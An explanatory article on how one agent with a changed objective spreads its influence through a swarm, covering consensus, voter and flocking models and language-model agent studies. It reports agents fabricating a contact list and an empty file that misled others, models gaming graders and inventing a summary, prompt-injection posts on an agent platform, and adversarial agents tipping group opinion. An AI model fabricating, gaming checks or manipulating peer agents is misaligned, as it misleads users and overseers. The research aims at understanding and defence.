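# How altering one agent's objective changes the behaviour of a swarm

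## What it means to alter one agent's objective

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a swarm is a group of agents that coordinate mainly by reacting to one another, with no central controller deciding each step. A small swarm might be ten hospital robots that carry parcels between wards, slow down when another robot comes close, and take a side corridor when the main one is full. Each robot is an agent, meaning a machine or program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. An agent's objective is whatever its behaviour works towards, whether that comes from a rule, a reward, an instruction or training. Having an objective in this sense does not imply that the agent wants anything. The robots' movements together form a traffic pattern that nobody planned, and this pattern is the swarm's collective behaviour.

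Suppose someone now tells one robot to block the main corridor. The other nine keep the same software and the same objective. They queue, then turn off into the side corridors, and if those are narrow, deliveries to a distant ward may stop. The robot blocking the corridor is the altered agent, the one member whose objective differs from the one its designers intended for all members. Designers usually build and test such groups on the assumption that every member has the intended objective.

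Agents can also be pure software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model plans, uses tools and exchanges messages to carry out a task. The model works from text called its context, which may include the user's request, messages from other agents and the contents of files. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. A new paragraph in the context can change what the agent does without changing any weights, so altering such an agent may only require adding text to its context.

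### Objectives, roles, beliefs and breakdowns

A member with a different job does not necessarily have a different objective. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) describe a software team whose planner, executor and reviewer do different things but share the goal of producing code. They count an objective as individual if the agent can pursue it even when it conflicts with the objectives of other agents or of the system. The corridor blocker has an individual objective in this sense, whereas a robot that holds doors open for the others has only a role.

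Altering a robot's objective is different from giving it a wrong belief or breaking its hardware. A robot whose map wrongly marks the main corridor as closed will disrupt traffic, but it can go back to normal once its camera shows that the corridor is open. A robot whose objective is to block traffic has no reason to leave when it learns that a ward is waiting for medicine, and if the other robots find a way round, it may go and block that too. A robot with a dead motor could sit in the same spot and cause the same queue on the first morning, but it will not follow the others to the side corridor.

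Correcting an agent's false belief only works if the agent accepts the evidence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of the agents were organising an event, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. All four agents still had the objective of holding the event, but an observer who saw only the search might well have thought that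 an objective had changed.

Two older fields have their own names for a difficult group member. Physicists who model the spread of opinions use "zealot" for a stubborn agent, which influences others but never changes its own position. Computer scientists use "Byzantine" for an agent that may behave in any way, through fault or malice, including telling different things to different members. A Byzantine agent needs no objective. It represents the worst case, and in the basic version of the problem a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are Byzantine. An altered agent may fit either description or neither; the corridor robot, for example, is stubborn but so far has not given other members false information.

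### How one member's objective comes to differ

An attacker may take over an agent, for instance by breaking into one robot's control software and sending it to the corridor. Less directly, an attacker may plant instructions in something the agent will read. Reid and colleagues report that Riegler and Gautam documented 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, including 60 copies of a post containing commands for any AI agent that read it. An objective can also be wrong from the start. An operator who scores a robot on metres travelled may get a robot that drives up and down the corridor without any parcels. An agent can also drift to another objective when it cannot do its task. A program asked to summarise an article whose file is empty may instead try to produce something that looks like a summary.

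Research on goal misspecification covers both bad specification and drift. It studies how a system ends up working towards something other than what its designers meant. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective but missing its intent. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded instead of doing the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats the two as closely related, with reward hacking emphasising the grading mechanism. Some researchers use the terms interchangeably.

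Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the grading has no flaw. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a system achieving the intended objective in conditions like those of its training but pursuing a different one in use. If every parcel in training went to the third floor, a robot may have learned "go to the third floor" instead of the intended "go to the address", and nobody will notice until a parcel has to go to the second floor. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, in which such an agent "retains its capabilities" and "pursues the wrong goal". An altered agent likewise differs from a broken one because it can still navigate, plan and write as well as its neighbours.

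The empty file comes from a real test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, the model works through a set of tasks, each described in its own text file, but one of the files is empty. The model learns that a grading program will check only loosely that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the grading program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. All the leading models in the study, most of them from 2025, gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. The paper also compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which rewards a model for reaching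 correct answers through step-by-step work. In every pair, the trained model gamed more often, by 32% to 170%. Giving a model explicit permission to stop when it could not do the task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

These tests each involved one model, with no neighbours to influence. If all ten robots run the same badly specified software, they all share the flaw, so there is no single altered agent. A lone altered agent appears when the flaw affects only one member's settings or role. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of a flaw in a role, in which a verifier gives too much weight to its duty to let through only sound answers and starts rejecting results that already meet the team's goal. The survey calls this goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall one. It happens here without any attack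 on the verifier, which still performs its own narrow duty fairly well.

### How the rest of the group feels it

The blocker can affect nearby robots without sending any signal, simply by being in their way. Messages let it affect robots farther away. If the robots tell one another which routes are free, the blocker can clear a corridor it has never visited by reporting that the west wing is closed. Shared records, such as a common map or a folder of files, act more slowly, but their effects last longer because a false entry remains after the agent that wrote it is switched off. In the AI Village, an error spread from one agent to the next in this way through the empty file.

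The remaining way a changed objective can affect a swarm is through habits that members learned by training together. If nine robots have practised for months with a tenth that always gives way at junctions, they may have learned not to brake there. If a new objective stops the tenth robot from giving way, that habit becomes dangerous even before the robot sends a message or writes anything down.

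Which members an altered agent can reach depends on the group's topology, the pattern of which members can observe or send messages to which others. A robot whose announcements go to all nine others can directly reach more of the group than one that can signal only to the robot behind it, even if both have identical software and the same altered objective.

### Why testing the members separately is not enough

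A group's response may be quite regular once someone has seen it, yet still be unpredictable from tests of its members one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes a small demonstration with driving. One language model was trained on American conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Forty simulations with an old model (GPT-3.5) are weak evidence about real traffic, but the argument does not depend on the exact rate. Each model had learned a good rule, and testing either one against its own rule would have found nothing wrong.

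Neither driver had an altered objective either, since both were trying to let the ambulance through. A group can therefore fail badly with every member's objective intact, which is a reason for caution about ending the search for causes once an altered agent is found in a failed group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, writing that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

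The number of altered agents also matters. The side corridors may absorb the traffic when one robot blocks the main route but jam completely when two do. A tipping point is the number or share of altered agents beyond which the whole group moves to a different stable state. Below that point, a test with one altered agent may look reassuring but be little help in predicting what happens with two.

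### Running the group with and without the altered agent

The basic way to measure influence is to run the same group twice, once with an ordinary tenth robot and once with the altered one, and compare what the other nine do:

*influence = average result for the nine without the altered agent − average result for the nine with it*

Only the other nine robots' deliveries count, because the tenth robot's own missing deliveries don't show an effect on the others. Suppose the nine complete 180 deliveries a day with an ordinary tenth robot and 120 with the blocker, which is 60 fewer. If a switched-off robot in the same spot reduces their total by 50, then 50 of the lost deliveries come from having an obstacle there and only 10 from the altered objective. These figures need to be averages over repeated runs because, as Reid and colleagues note, a group of language-model agents that starts twice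 from the same state may not end up in the same state.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, made a comparison of this kind with language models managing a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set one objective, maximum profit, while news and messages in the simulation pushed for low emissions instead. At each step they scored the model's drift:

*drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in on-goal stocks − money in off-goal stocks) ÷ total budget*

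Portfolios are scored from 0 (wholly on goal) to 1 (wholly off goal). From a clean start, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 0 for 30 steps. The newer models were then given the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stayed near 0 before, generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued profit. The inherited record came from a single run, so the size of the effect may differ with other records. Still, the result casts doubt on clean-start tests as a guide to how a model will behave when it continues another model's work.

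That experiment has one handover, so it measures direct influence. Second-hop spread is influence from an agent that was itself influenced. If six robots hear the blocker's false notice about the west wing and avoid the wing, the influence is direct. If those six repeat the notice to three robots that were out of the blocker's range, the change in the three is second-hop spread. A single total of nine misled robots hides this difference, which affects what to do next. Removing the blocker stops its own broadcasts, but it doesn't stop the misled robots from repeating the notice to each other. As a rough rule, the notice then dies out if each misled robot misleads, on average, fewer than one other.

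When each affected agent misleads more than one other, the number affected can grow very fast. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through simulated networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents starts at one and doubles every round, it passes a million after 20 rounds. An experimenter can look for indirect spread by cutting every direct link from the altered agent to some members and checking whether those members change anyway.

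After a real incident, investigators usually have only logs, with no second run to compare. Sometimes they can't identify the cause even from complete logs. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step.

### How researchers class these failures

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share an objective. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives differ, and collusion is cooperation where the designers wanted competition, for example between sellers in a market. Altering one robot's objective therefore makes conflict possible in a group that could previously only miscoordinate. The report also lists seven risk factors that can produce any of these failures. The two most relevant to a single altered agent are network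 effects, where a small change in one part of a network can shift the whole, and multi-agent security, which includes attacks that pass from one agent to the next. The report excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so the question of how one agent comes to have a wrong objective falls mostly to misspecification research. Research on groups covers how the agent's neighbours respond. Studying an altered agent in a swarm requires both kinds of research, which have largely been carried out separately.

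The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues groups risks by who is in a position to intervene. Where one organisation runs every agent, it lists miscoordination, along with propagation and contagion, in which errors, false beliefs or planted instructions spread from agent to agent. Where several organisations share a platform under common rules, it adds failures of strategy, incentives and shared infrastructure. A third category covers open environments with no governing authority. For testing, the framework advises organisations to assemble the whole system in a controlled setting, corrupt some of what passes between the agents, and measure whether the group contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. For groups that span several organisations, it recommends joint exercises with an artificially compromised agent, because testing agents individually cannot reliably show how far a compromise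 would spread.

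## One agent that never changes its opinion

A stubborn agent is the easiest altered agent to analyse. Suppose that each of 100 delivery robots holds a number between 0 and 1 for how sure it is that the west wing is closed. The wing is open, and 99 of the robots start at 0. The last robot's objective is to keep traffic out of the wing, so it always reports 1. The effect on the other 99 depends largely on how each of them combines the reports it receives. If they average the reports, the stubborn robot eventually convinces them all. If they copy one neighbour at random, the outcome depends on who can copy whom and on the size of the group. If they side with the majority, one stubborn robot usually has no effect.

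### Averaging all the reports

The statistician Morris DeGroot introduced the averaging model in 1974. Each agent, as Wolitzky (2022) explains in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions, using weights that never change. In the simplest case every agent hears every other and all the weights are equal, so each ordinary robot moves to the average of the whole group. Call the size of the group n and the shared opinion of the ordinary robots x. The stubborn robot contributes 1 to the sum and the other n − 1 robots contribute x each, which gives

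*new x = (1 + (n − 1)x) ÷ n*

The distance the ordinary robots still have to go is 1 − x. Subtracting both sides of the equation from 1 shows that each step multiplies this distance by (n − 1)/n. The distance starts at 1, so after t steps

*x = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^t*

In a group of 100, the remaining distance shrinks by 1% per step. The ordinary robots are at 0.01 after one step and about 0.02 after two, and they pass one half at step 69.

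| Robots in the group | Steps until the others pass 0.5 | Steps until the others pass 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

The stubborn agent takes about ten times as long to capture a group ten times as large, but it eventually captures a group of any size. A larger group can still help if there is a deadline. If 100 robots must decide after ten steps, the stubborn one will have moved the others only to about 0.1. It has far more steps in a team whose members stay in contact for days.

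The starting opinion of 1 has little effect by itself. If the hundredth robot starts at 1 but then averages like the others, all 100 robots move to 0.01 at the first step and stay there. Its opinion of 1 enters the average only once, whereas the stubborn robot's enters at every step, and no other robot has a fixed opinion to counteract it.

Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that one agent with a fixed value draws all the others to that value as long as a chain of neighbours leads from it to each of them. This happens even though the other agents have private objectives. Each one averages the values it hears, then takes a small step towards the value that suits it best. The standard method shrinks these steps towards zero so that the group can settle, and they eventually become too small to hold the agents back. According to *Opinion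 dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016), the starting opinion of any ordinary member that a stubborn agent influences, directly or through others, has no weight in the final result. The outcome would therefore be the same even if all 99 robots had initially seen for themselves that the wing is open.

In *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021), Amir, Arieli and colleagues call the averaging model "highly non-robust" because a single agent that breaks the rule can move the consensus to any value. This weakness is easy to reduce if each ordinary robot always gives some weight to its starting opinion and the rest to the group average, a variant known as the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If the starting opinion gets half the weight, the 99 robots settle where x = ½ × (1 + 99x)/100, which is just under 0.01. Even if it gets only 1% of the weight, they settle just below 0.5. The drawback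 is that robots that start with a wrong opinion also keep part of it permanently.

Language-model agents don't follow either formula exactly, but researchers can measure which one they resemble. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 Llama 3.2 agents discussed four topics for ten rounds. Each agent took a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), wrote a short justification, and saw every other agent's position and justification. Up to ten stubborn agents always stayed at +2. The rest started between −1 and +1 and could move by at most one point per round. On AI safety regulation, these other agents moved by an average of 0.02 points with no stubborn agents, 0.25 with two, and 1.49 with ten.

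Berjawi and colleagues compare this with a Friedkin–Johnsen model in which the starting opinion has half the weight. That model gives shifts of only 0.10 and 0.47, and they conclude that language-model agents are more susceptible to a stubborn minority than classical models predict. This conclusion depends on the choice of classical model, because plain averaging over the same ten rounds would give shifts of about 0.67 and 1.79, larger than those of the Llama agents. On this topic, the agents therefore behaved as if they gave their earlier opinions some weight, but less than half.

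The results on the other three topics are harder to interpret, because the agents drifted towards +2 by 0.66 to 0.78 even without a stubborn agent. On climate change, they drifted slightly less with two stubborn agents than with none. The study used a single small model and never tested a lone stubborn agent, so it shows that a stubborn minority of 4% can matter on some topics, but not what effect one stubborn agent in 50 would have.

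### Copying one neighbour

Averaging makes sense for opinions that come in degrees, but a robot often has to choose between two options, such as the west and east corridors. Physicists study such choices with the voter model. Members sit at the points of a grid, and at each step one random member copies the choice of a random neighbour. It is as likely to copy a lone dissenter as any other neighbour, because it doesn't count how many neighbours agree.

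Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, calculated how one member that favours one option affects an infinite grid that starts evenly split on average. This zealot is slightly weaker than a stubborn agent because it copies its neighbours as the others do, though it also switches back to its favourite option spontaneously at a fixed rate. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), physicists first used "zealot" for biased members like this one and later mostly for members that never change their opinion.

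On a line, where each member has two neighbours, everyone eventually adopts the zealot's choice, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of time. Everyone also adopts it on a flat grid, but the gap shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to one over the logarithm of time. Mobilia's formulas illustrate the difference for a member ten places from a zealot that switches back at a moderate rate, where one unit of time is long enough for each member to copy a neighbour two to four times. On the line, this member moves nine-tenths of the way to the zealot's opinion in about 4,000 units. On the grid, it moves half the way in about 10,000 units and needs around 10^20 to move nine-tenths.

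In three dimensions, the zealot never wins over the whole grid. Its effect on the average opinion shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from it. In an example Mobilia works out, a member a little over three places away holds the zealot's choice only about 52% of the time, up from 50%. The same formula gives about 55% for a zealot that never wavers.

The reason is that each member's opinion can be traced back to the neighbour it last copied, then to the neighbour that one had copied before, and so on. This trail moves from neighbour to neighbour at random. If it reaches the zealot at a moment when the zealot had imposed its favoured opinion, the member has that opinion. On a line or a flat grid, a random trail that goes on long enough is certain to reach any given point. In three dimensions, the trail has so many ways to wander off that it may never reach that point, and the chance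 of reaching it falls with distance.

This protection exists only on endless grids, and real swarms are finite. In a finite swarm the trail cannot escape, and copying stops changing opinions only once everybody agrees with the zealot. The zealot therefore wins in three dimensions as well. It may even win sooner there, since Mobilia estimates that doubling the number of members makes a line take about four times as long to capture, but a three-dimensional block only about twice as long. The layout of a small swarm whose members copy one another therefore gives little protection against a stubborn robot.

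If every member can copy every other, the average opinion follows almost the same curve as it does under averaging. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) found in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* that, in a group with zealots who never change their opinion, the average opinion approaches its final value at a rate equal to the zealots' share of the group. If each member has on average one chance to copy per round, one zealot among 100 members converts half the others after about 69 rounds. This curve is an average over many runs, and in any one run the number of converts rises and falls at random along the way.

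The main result is that with one zealot for each option, the group never settles, and over a long period every possible split is equally common. With more zealots on each side, the split stays closer to even, and how close depends on the number of zealots, not the size of the group. Fifty on each side keep a million voters within about five percentage points of an even split roughly two-thirds of the time. One member that always gives the correct answer can thus stop one that always gives the wrong answer from winning the group over for good. But it can't make the group reliably right, and someone has to know the correct answer in advance.

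### Following a visible majority

A member that can see everyone's choice may not simply copy one at random. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured what language models do in this position. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from renewable energy versus fossil fuels to pizza versus pasta. In the main experiments, 50 agents ran the same model. At each step, one random agent received a shuffled list of the other agents and their opinions, and replied with the opinion it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps or of its own previous choice, and no instruction to agree with the others.

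De Marzo and colleagues describe the state of the group by a number m, which is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split, 1 if everyone supports the first opinion and −1 if everyone supports the second. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed one formula:

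*P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}*

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. When β is 0, the model ignores the others and picks at random. The number h is the model's own bias, positive if the model leans towards the first opinion and negative if towards the second.

If β = 2, there is no bias, and ten of 50 agents dissent from the first opinion, then m = 0.6. An agent that copied a random member would join the dissenters about 20% of the time, but under the formula it does so only about 8% of the time. The dissenters therefore lose supporters faster than they gain them, and a lone dissenter fails to shift the majority. Random copying does not pull agents back towards the majority in this way.

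The same pull can hold a group to an opinion that its members are biased against. When fifty agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always converged on the first. When 90% of them started on the second, almost every run ended there instead. The paper calls a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, regardless of which opinion is better.

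A majority for the disfavoured opinion can last only if β is greater than 1 and the bias, h, is small enough. At β = 2, for example, h must be below about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test this, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs that majority would last. Gemma agents always returned to renewable energy, even when nearly all of them started on fossil fuels.

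#### How many stubborn agents it takes

De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents to groups of 50 ordinary ones and later withdrew them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to the other opinion, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group went back to its original opinion once the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

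The paper's abstract refers to "small numbers of adversarial agents", but the 35 adversarial agents made up 41% of the combined group of 85. Fewer would probably have been enough, because the group also changed sides in a slower test that never used more than 30. The paper reports that in some cases fewer than 10% were enough in groups of 50 or more. That is still a few agents in a group of 50, and none of these results shows one agent succeeding alone.

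The formula explains why one is rarely enough. It predicts the group's tipping point as a ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents. At β = 2 with no bias, this ratio works out at about 0.19, so a group of 50 needs ten stubborn agents. At β = 3 it needs about 17. One stubborn agent tips a group of 50 only if the group is already close to changing sides. With β = 2, this means that the ordinary agents' own bias against the opinion they hold must lie between about 0.23 and 0.27. If it were any stronger, they would change sides without help. (These figures ignore chance swings, which can tip a small group a little early.)

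Strong conformity thus makes it harder to change a group's opinion and also harder to change it back. De Marzo and colleagues slowly increased the number of stubborn agents on one side, reduced it to zero and built it up on the other, then reversed the process. The group kept its opinion well past the point where the pressure was equal in both directions. With the same stubborn agents present, it could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger earlier. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it also occurs in iron that stays magnetic after a magnet is removed. The individual agents had no memory, so the past affected them only through the list of current opinions that each one received.

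The effect of removing a stubborn agent depends on which of the three rules the robots follow. Suppose the group has moved halfway to the agent's opinion when an operator removes it. Averaging robots stay at 0.5 because they all agree. Robots that copy at random continue until they are unanimous, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of supporters at the time of removal, here one half. Robots that follow the majority return to their old choice if the group has not passed its tipping point, and otherwise complete the change without the agent.

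De Marzo and colleagues found the same S-shaped curve with five versions of the prompt, three settings for the randomness of the model's answers, and groups of 20 to 500. Larger groups tended to show weaker bias and equal or stronger conformity, so they may be somewhat easier to trap in a wrong-way majority. The prompt did affect which opinion pairs could trap a group. The agents saw only labels, without arguments or evidence, and had no earlier opinion to defend, unlike the Llama agents in the study by Berjawi and colleagues. Agents that could check a fact might conform less. The nine models were small or inexpensive, and mostly from 2025, but in the three model families where the researchers could compare sizes, the larger model usually followed the majority more closely.

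A single altered agent could pass a tipping point of ten or 35 by registering under many names. The ordinary agents respond to the opinions they see listed, whether or not each comes from a separate agent, so if one agent registers 35 names, it counts as 35 stubborn agents. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can also appear larger than it is by posting more or by using bots. Checking that each member votes only once may therefore protect a group that follows the majority more than making each member harder to hijack.

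### Discarding extreme reports

Engineers who want robots or sensors to agree on a number usually can't give up averaging, so they have looked for a safer form of it. The best-known method is W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), which LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. The designer first chooses F, the largest number of altered members the group should withstand. At every step, each ordinary member takes the values it has received and discards the F highest of those above its own value and the F lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages its own value with the rest.

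In the group of 100 robots with F = 1, each ordinary robot starts at 0 and receives one value above its own, the stubborn robot's 1. It discards that value and averages 99 zeros, so it stays at 0 at every step.

The stubborn robot could try a less conspicuous value. Suppose the honest robots start spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and it always reports 0.58. At the first step most robots keep this value, because a few honest robots report higher ones, but it raises their average by less than 0.001. After that step all the honest robots are close to 0.5, so 0.58 is the highest value in the group and they discard it from then on. In a sparser network the honest robots take longer to agree, so the stubborn robot can influence them for longer. LeBlanc and colleagues guarantee only that honest members stay within the range of their starting values. In their example, with 14 members and few links,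 they warn that the altered member may still steer the result to a value of its choice inside that range.

Choosing F too low removes the protection. If two robots always report 1 while F is still 1, each ordinary robot discards one of the two reports and keeps the other. The group's remaining distance to 1 is then multiplied by 98/99 at each step, so the two robots pull the group to 1 about as fast as one did under plain averaging.

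Choosing F too high for the network can prevent agreement even among honest members. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with two groups of four, in which each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. One group starts at one value, the other starts at a different value, and F is 2. Every member sees two values that differ from its own and discards both, so no member ever changes its value. This network is well connected by the usual measure, since splitting it would require removing five members.

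W-MSR requires enough direct links between any two parts of the network. For any two groups with no members in common, either every member of one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own group, or at least F + 1 members across the two groups must each have that many. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, the honest members always reach agreement despite up to F altered ones, provided that each altered member sends the same value to all its neighbours. If the condition does not hold, some choice of starting values and altered members prevents agreement.

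A fully connected group meets the condition best. With 100 members, it can withstand up to 49 altered ones if each sends the same message to everyone. Byzantine members can send different messages to different neighbours. For them, a similar condition applies to the links among the honest members alone, and the group can withstand only 33, which matches the classical limit of fewer than a third.

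The condition is hard to check for sparse networks because it covers every possible pair of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method. Robots also gain and lose contact as they move. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) still uses W-MSR and relies on the network meeting the condition at all times. LeBlanc and colleagues show that the network only needs to meet the condition repeatedly, provided the gaps between those times don't keep growing. In their simulation, they cut about half the links in nine of every ten steps, and the honest members still agreed, but more slowly.

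Amir and colleagues propose another remedy, in which agents average as before but round the result to coarse steps. If the 99 robots round to the nearest tenth, the first average of 0.01 becomes 0 again and the stubborn robot makes no progress.

#### An honest member with unusual evidence

Both remedies have a serious drawback, because they can also eliminate a correct opinion that only one robot holds. Suppose the west wing is closed and only one robot has been there to see it. That robot reports 1 and the other 99 report 0. With F = 1, the 99 discard its report just as they discarded the stubborn robot's. The robot that saw the wing also discards one report, a zero, and averages the rest with its own value, which falls to about 0.01 after one step and about 0.0001 after two. The robots now agree that the wing is open, including the one that saw it was closed. Rounding to the nearest tenth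 has the same result after one step.

Plain averaging would hardly have helped, since an honest witness that averages moves the group by only 0.01. If the witness had never changed its report, plain averaging would eventually have brought everyone to the truth, but under W-MSR the others would have kept discarding that report. A rule based only on the reported numbers cannot distinguish a stubborn liar from a stubborn witness. The robots would need other information, such as a photograph of the closed door or a report from a second robot sent to look.

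Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the difficulty is not limited to this one rule. They consider groups in which each member has a private penalty for every possible decision, and the group wants the decision with the lowest total penalty. If a method always finds that decision when all members are honest, a single altered member can use the same method to bring the group to any decision it likes, and no one can detect it.

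The proof can be illustrated with robots choosing a meeting point along a corridor, where each robot's objective is to minimise the distance it must travel multiplied by the weight of its load. The altered robot wants everyone at the far end. It follows the method but acts as though it were standing at the far end with a load heavier than all the others combined. If that position and load were real, the far end would be the best meeting point, so the method must choose it. The other robots have no grounds for rejecting this choice, because a robot might really have such a load.

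Sundaram and Gharesifard therefore add the same kind of filtering to their own method and settle for a weaker guarantee. On a suitable network, the honest members end up somewhere between the lowest and highest decisions they would individually prefer, which may not be the decision with the lowest total cost. But their proof assumes that a member's costs can be any size. If all the robots carry equal loads and everyone knows it, the best meeting point is the middle robot's position, and one robot that lies about where it is can move this point no farther than the next robot along.

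## Moving groups whose members want to go different ways

Drones in a flock that must stay within radio range of one another cannot each take their own route, as robots that disagree about a corridor can. A drone with a different destination therefore gives in, pulls the others off course or leaves. The stubborn robot among averaging robots could keep its value fixed forever and still influence all the others, but an altered agent in a moving group influences the others only while it is near them, and heading for its own goal may take it out of range.

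### Steering without signals

Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated schools and flocks in which a few members guide the rest simply by moving. Five times a second, each member picks a direction by these rules:

1. If any neighbour is closer than a set minimum distance, turn away from it. This rule overrides the next one.
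2. Otherwise, move towards the neighbours within six times that distance and align with them. The member adds up arrows of equal length, one pointing at each neighbour and one along each neighbour's heading, and rescales the sum to length 1.
3. A member with a preferred direction then adds an arrow of length ω pointing that way.

If d is the direction from the first two rules and g is the preferred direction, the result is

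*new direction = (d + ωg) ÷ |d + ωg|*

Each member also makes small random errors and has a maximum turning speed. Couzin and colleagues call members with a preferred direction "informed". The others have no preferred direction and cannot tell which members are informed.

Suppose a drone's neighbours are drawing it north while its own goal lies east. With ω = 0.5 it heads 27° east of north, with ω = 1 it heads 45° east, and with ω = 2 it heads 63° east. If its goal lies due south, it keeps flying north when ω is below 1 and turns round when ω is above 1.

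When all the informed members prefer the same direction, a larger group needs a smaller share of them to hold a given course. In groups of 50, Couzin and colleagues found that accuracy was levelling off at around five informed members, or 10%. They also cite honeybee swarms, in which about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. A smaller share of a larger group can still be more members, since 5% of 200 is ten, so the result doesn't mean that one hijacked drone steers a big flock more easily than a small one. The uninformed members in these runs had no preferred direction, whereas a hijacked drone in a working flock has to draw the others away from their own destination.

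### Pulling too hard

A drone that gives its own goal very little weight (a small ω) follows its neighbours almost entirely. A larger ω makes it a better leader, up to a point. With five informed members in a group of 50, raising ω made the group's course more accurate but the group more likely to split. With one informed member in 50, ω made little difference to accuracy.

A determined member loses its influence by leaving the group. Members in the model move one minimum distance per second and notice neighbours up to six minimum distances away. If a drone at the back of the flock turns round and flies the opposite way, the gap grows by two minimum distances per second, and after about three seconds no other member responds to it. A less determined drone that stays with the flock can keep influencing its direction for the whole journey. A safety test that uses only an extremely determined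 altered agent may therefore underestimate how much a moderately determined one can influence the swarm.

### Averaging two goals or choosing one

Couzin and colleagues next gave two sets of informed members different preferred directions. In a group of 100 with five informed members on each side, the group moved in the average direction when the two directions were close together and picked one of them at random when they were far apart. With six against five, the group usually went in the direction the six preferred if the angle between the directions was large enough, although no member could count how many were on each side.

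Leonard, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Decision versus compromise for animal groups in motion*, proved that a simplified version of this model has a critical angle. A collective choice of one direction is stable above this angle and unstable below it, where stable means that the group returns to that choice after a small disturbance.

*Collective conflict resolution in groups on the move* (Pinkoviezky, Couzin and Gov, 2018) presents a model in which such an angle can be worked out by hand. Each informed member either pulls towards its goal or stops pulling, and is more likely to pull when the group is moving towards that goal than when it is moving away. With little random noise, these rules favour whichever arrangement moves the group fastest.

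If a group has two equal camps and moves at speed 1 when every member pulls the same way, it moves at speed ½ when only one camp pulls. When both camps pull, toward goals separated by an angle θ, the group moves along the line midway between the goals. Each member contributes only the part of its pull that lies along that line, so the speed is cos(θ/2).

| Angle between the goals | Speed if both camps pull | Speed if one camp pulls | Favoured outcome |
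|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | Average direction |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.50 | Average direction |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 150° | 0.26 | 0.50 | One of the goals |

The critical angle is 120°. This matches the finding by Pinkoviezky and colleagues that, below that angle, equal camps never settle on one goal, no matter how low the noise is.

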